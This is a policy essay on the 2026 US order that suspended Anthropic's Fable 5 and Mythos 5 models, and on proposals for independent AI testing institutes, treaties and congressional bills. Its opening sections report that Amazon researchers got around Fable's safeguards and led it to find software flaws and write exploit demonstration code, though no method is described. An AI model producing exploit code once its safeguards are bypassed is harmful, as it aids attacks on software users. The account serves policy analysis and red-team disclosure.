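The most severe American action against an AI model in 2026 targeted an American company, Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding.

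On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company could not check its users' nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

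The legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. One rule the department cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order annulled.

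The evidence was also weak, at least on Anthropic's account. Amazon's method had led Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the order denied foreigners a capability that they could already get from a Chinese company's model.

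The department exempted some trusted American organisations from the Mythos ban on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government early access to new models, prompt warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. He also wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Alignment with American interests is a different standard from safety, and a Chinese laboratory could hardly meet it.

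### Relying on what companies claim

Rasser objects that a competitor's private report led to the shutdown without any known independent check. That competitor, Amazon, sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives are hard to judge. Sexton (2026) complains in *Check Before Launch* that the officials Amazon alerted had taken no part in the earlier safety testing, and doubts that they would have treated OpenAI the same way, even though GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, which made the June order look like retaliation. Rasser's argument does not depend on that suspicion, because even a sound accusation needs a fair procedure.

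The company's defence needs checking too, because the claim that other models could do the same comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI could have been more useful if officials had asked it to check Amazon's claim before they issued the order.

If the order was a false alarm, the government corrected it within 18 days. Anthropic had lawyers, existing agreements with government testers and direct access to senior officials. Anyone with access to other models could also give those models the same task and compare the results. A foreign laboratory accused of training an uncontrollable AI would have much less access to Washington, and it would have no finished model for anyone to test.

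### Protecting the testers from companies and politicians

Rasser wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and taxpayers rather than AI companies would fund it. Staff would have to wait before taking jobs in the industry, and the agency would have to publish unclassified findings. In an emergency, it would check a specific claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency explained it in writing within 30 days. A minor weakness would lead to a repair rather than a shutdown.

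The agency Rasser recommends would have helped in June. It would also cost more than the government now spends on CAISI, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, a tenth of what Rasser estimates its British counterpart spends. But fixed terms mainly protect an agency from a president's friends and enemies, and do less about an interest that nearly everyone in the government shares, such as beating China. Rasser himself recommends the agency partly to keep American AI ahead.

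Private auditors are another option. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the one that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluations that AI companies pay for themselves to the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let the companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Public-interest institutions would carry out the tests, and companies would have to guarantee access for several years so that they could not withdraw it after a bad result. Allied governments would also get seats. These rules deal well with the companies' influence, but a Chinese laboratory would still face a panel of Americans and their allies.

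### Using the same tests for everyone

A fairer tester would apply the same tests and the same consequences to domestic and foreign models. CAISI mostly applies the same tests when it measures ability, but applying the same consequences is harder. American companies give CAISI access before release, so they can fix weaknesses before the public hears of them, whereas CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after their release and publicised the faults.

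Uneven standards also make a finding less informative. In the earlier example, testers wrongly flagged 5% of safe projects, and a flagged project had a 27% chance of being dangerous. If testers distrusted a rival so much that they flagged 20% of its safe projects, then out of 1,000 projects they would still flag 18 dangerous ones, but also 196 safe ones. A flagged project would then have only an 8% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 14% needed to make coercion with a 10% chance of war worthwhile. A government that cares about accuracy should therefore want its testers to treat rivals fairly.

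Publishing the method helps outsiders find this kind of bias. CAISI's V4 evaluation lists the tests, the prices and the limits on how much computation each model could use. If the test questions must stay private, an institute in a neutral country could hold a copy and repeat the test. Testers could also grade answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### A network of institutes that could pause development

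Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The institutes would test models during development and could examine their internals as well as their responses. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that development paused. The treaty would need both the United States and China to join, and would ideally cover military models.

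Under the proposal, the testers' finding would work more like an order than a recommendation, in the terms used for the UN Security Council, although each government would enforce it at home. But institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so others would have to accept their results. American and Chinese institutes would then each clear their own country's models, and might be too lenient. Joint teams, like the British and American one that tested Kimi K3, would reduce this problem if they included testers from a rival country. The proposal also does not specify how many institutes must agree before a pause, or what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree.

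Ten governments already belong to a network of national AI testing institutes, which has published a list of good measurement practices, according to NIST. China is not a member. Rasser suggests adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. That would bring in expertise on chips, but Taiwan's membership would make it very hard for China to join, because Beijing claims the island as its territory.

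### What the bills in Congress would allow

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone test the models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the main differences:

| Bill | Who would test | Main power or limit |
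|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Sexton says an auditor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers to halt a project almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

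These powers would give coercion a much stronger legal basis than the June order had. They would also leave important decisions to the Commerce Secretary, the official who issued that order and celebrated DeepSeek's low scores. A president who wanted to help one company could still pressure the secretary.

The bills would do little about projects abroad. A licensing rule, like the EU's rules, could presumably keep an unapproved Chinese model off the market but could not stop a laboratory in Beijing from training one. No American law can put government evaluators inside a Chinese company without China's consent.

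### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. Under it, companies would assess the risks of training models, using them internally and releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block a model's training or use if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

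Amodei also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants stronger action against distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies time to be careful.

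That argument is plausible, since a company with a competitor close behind has a strong reason to skip safety work. But under the outline, an American company could resume training once it had improved its safeguards, while a Chinese company would lose its chips however safe it was. The chip controls would therefore give the Chinese company no reason to improve its safeguards. They target a rival because it is a rival, without a finding that any particular project is dangerous. They would also help Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, although the rest of the outline would restrict Anthropic too. Anthropic has already postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it plans to try a 14-day wait of its own.

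Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a longer American lead would not prevent a disaster, because an American company would cause it first.

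Chip controls would not reveal to American officials what a Chinese laboratory was doing either. In its published evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI tested models that the companies had already released. If a laboratory kept its most dangerous model secret, CAISI could not test it, and the government would have to rely on spies when considering the kind of strike CNAS wants it to rehearse.
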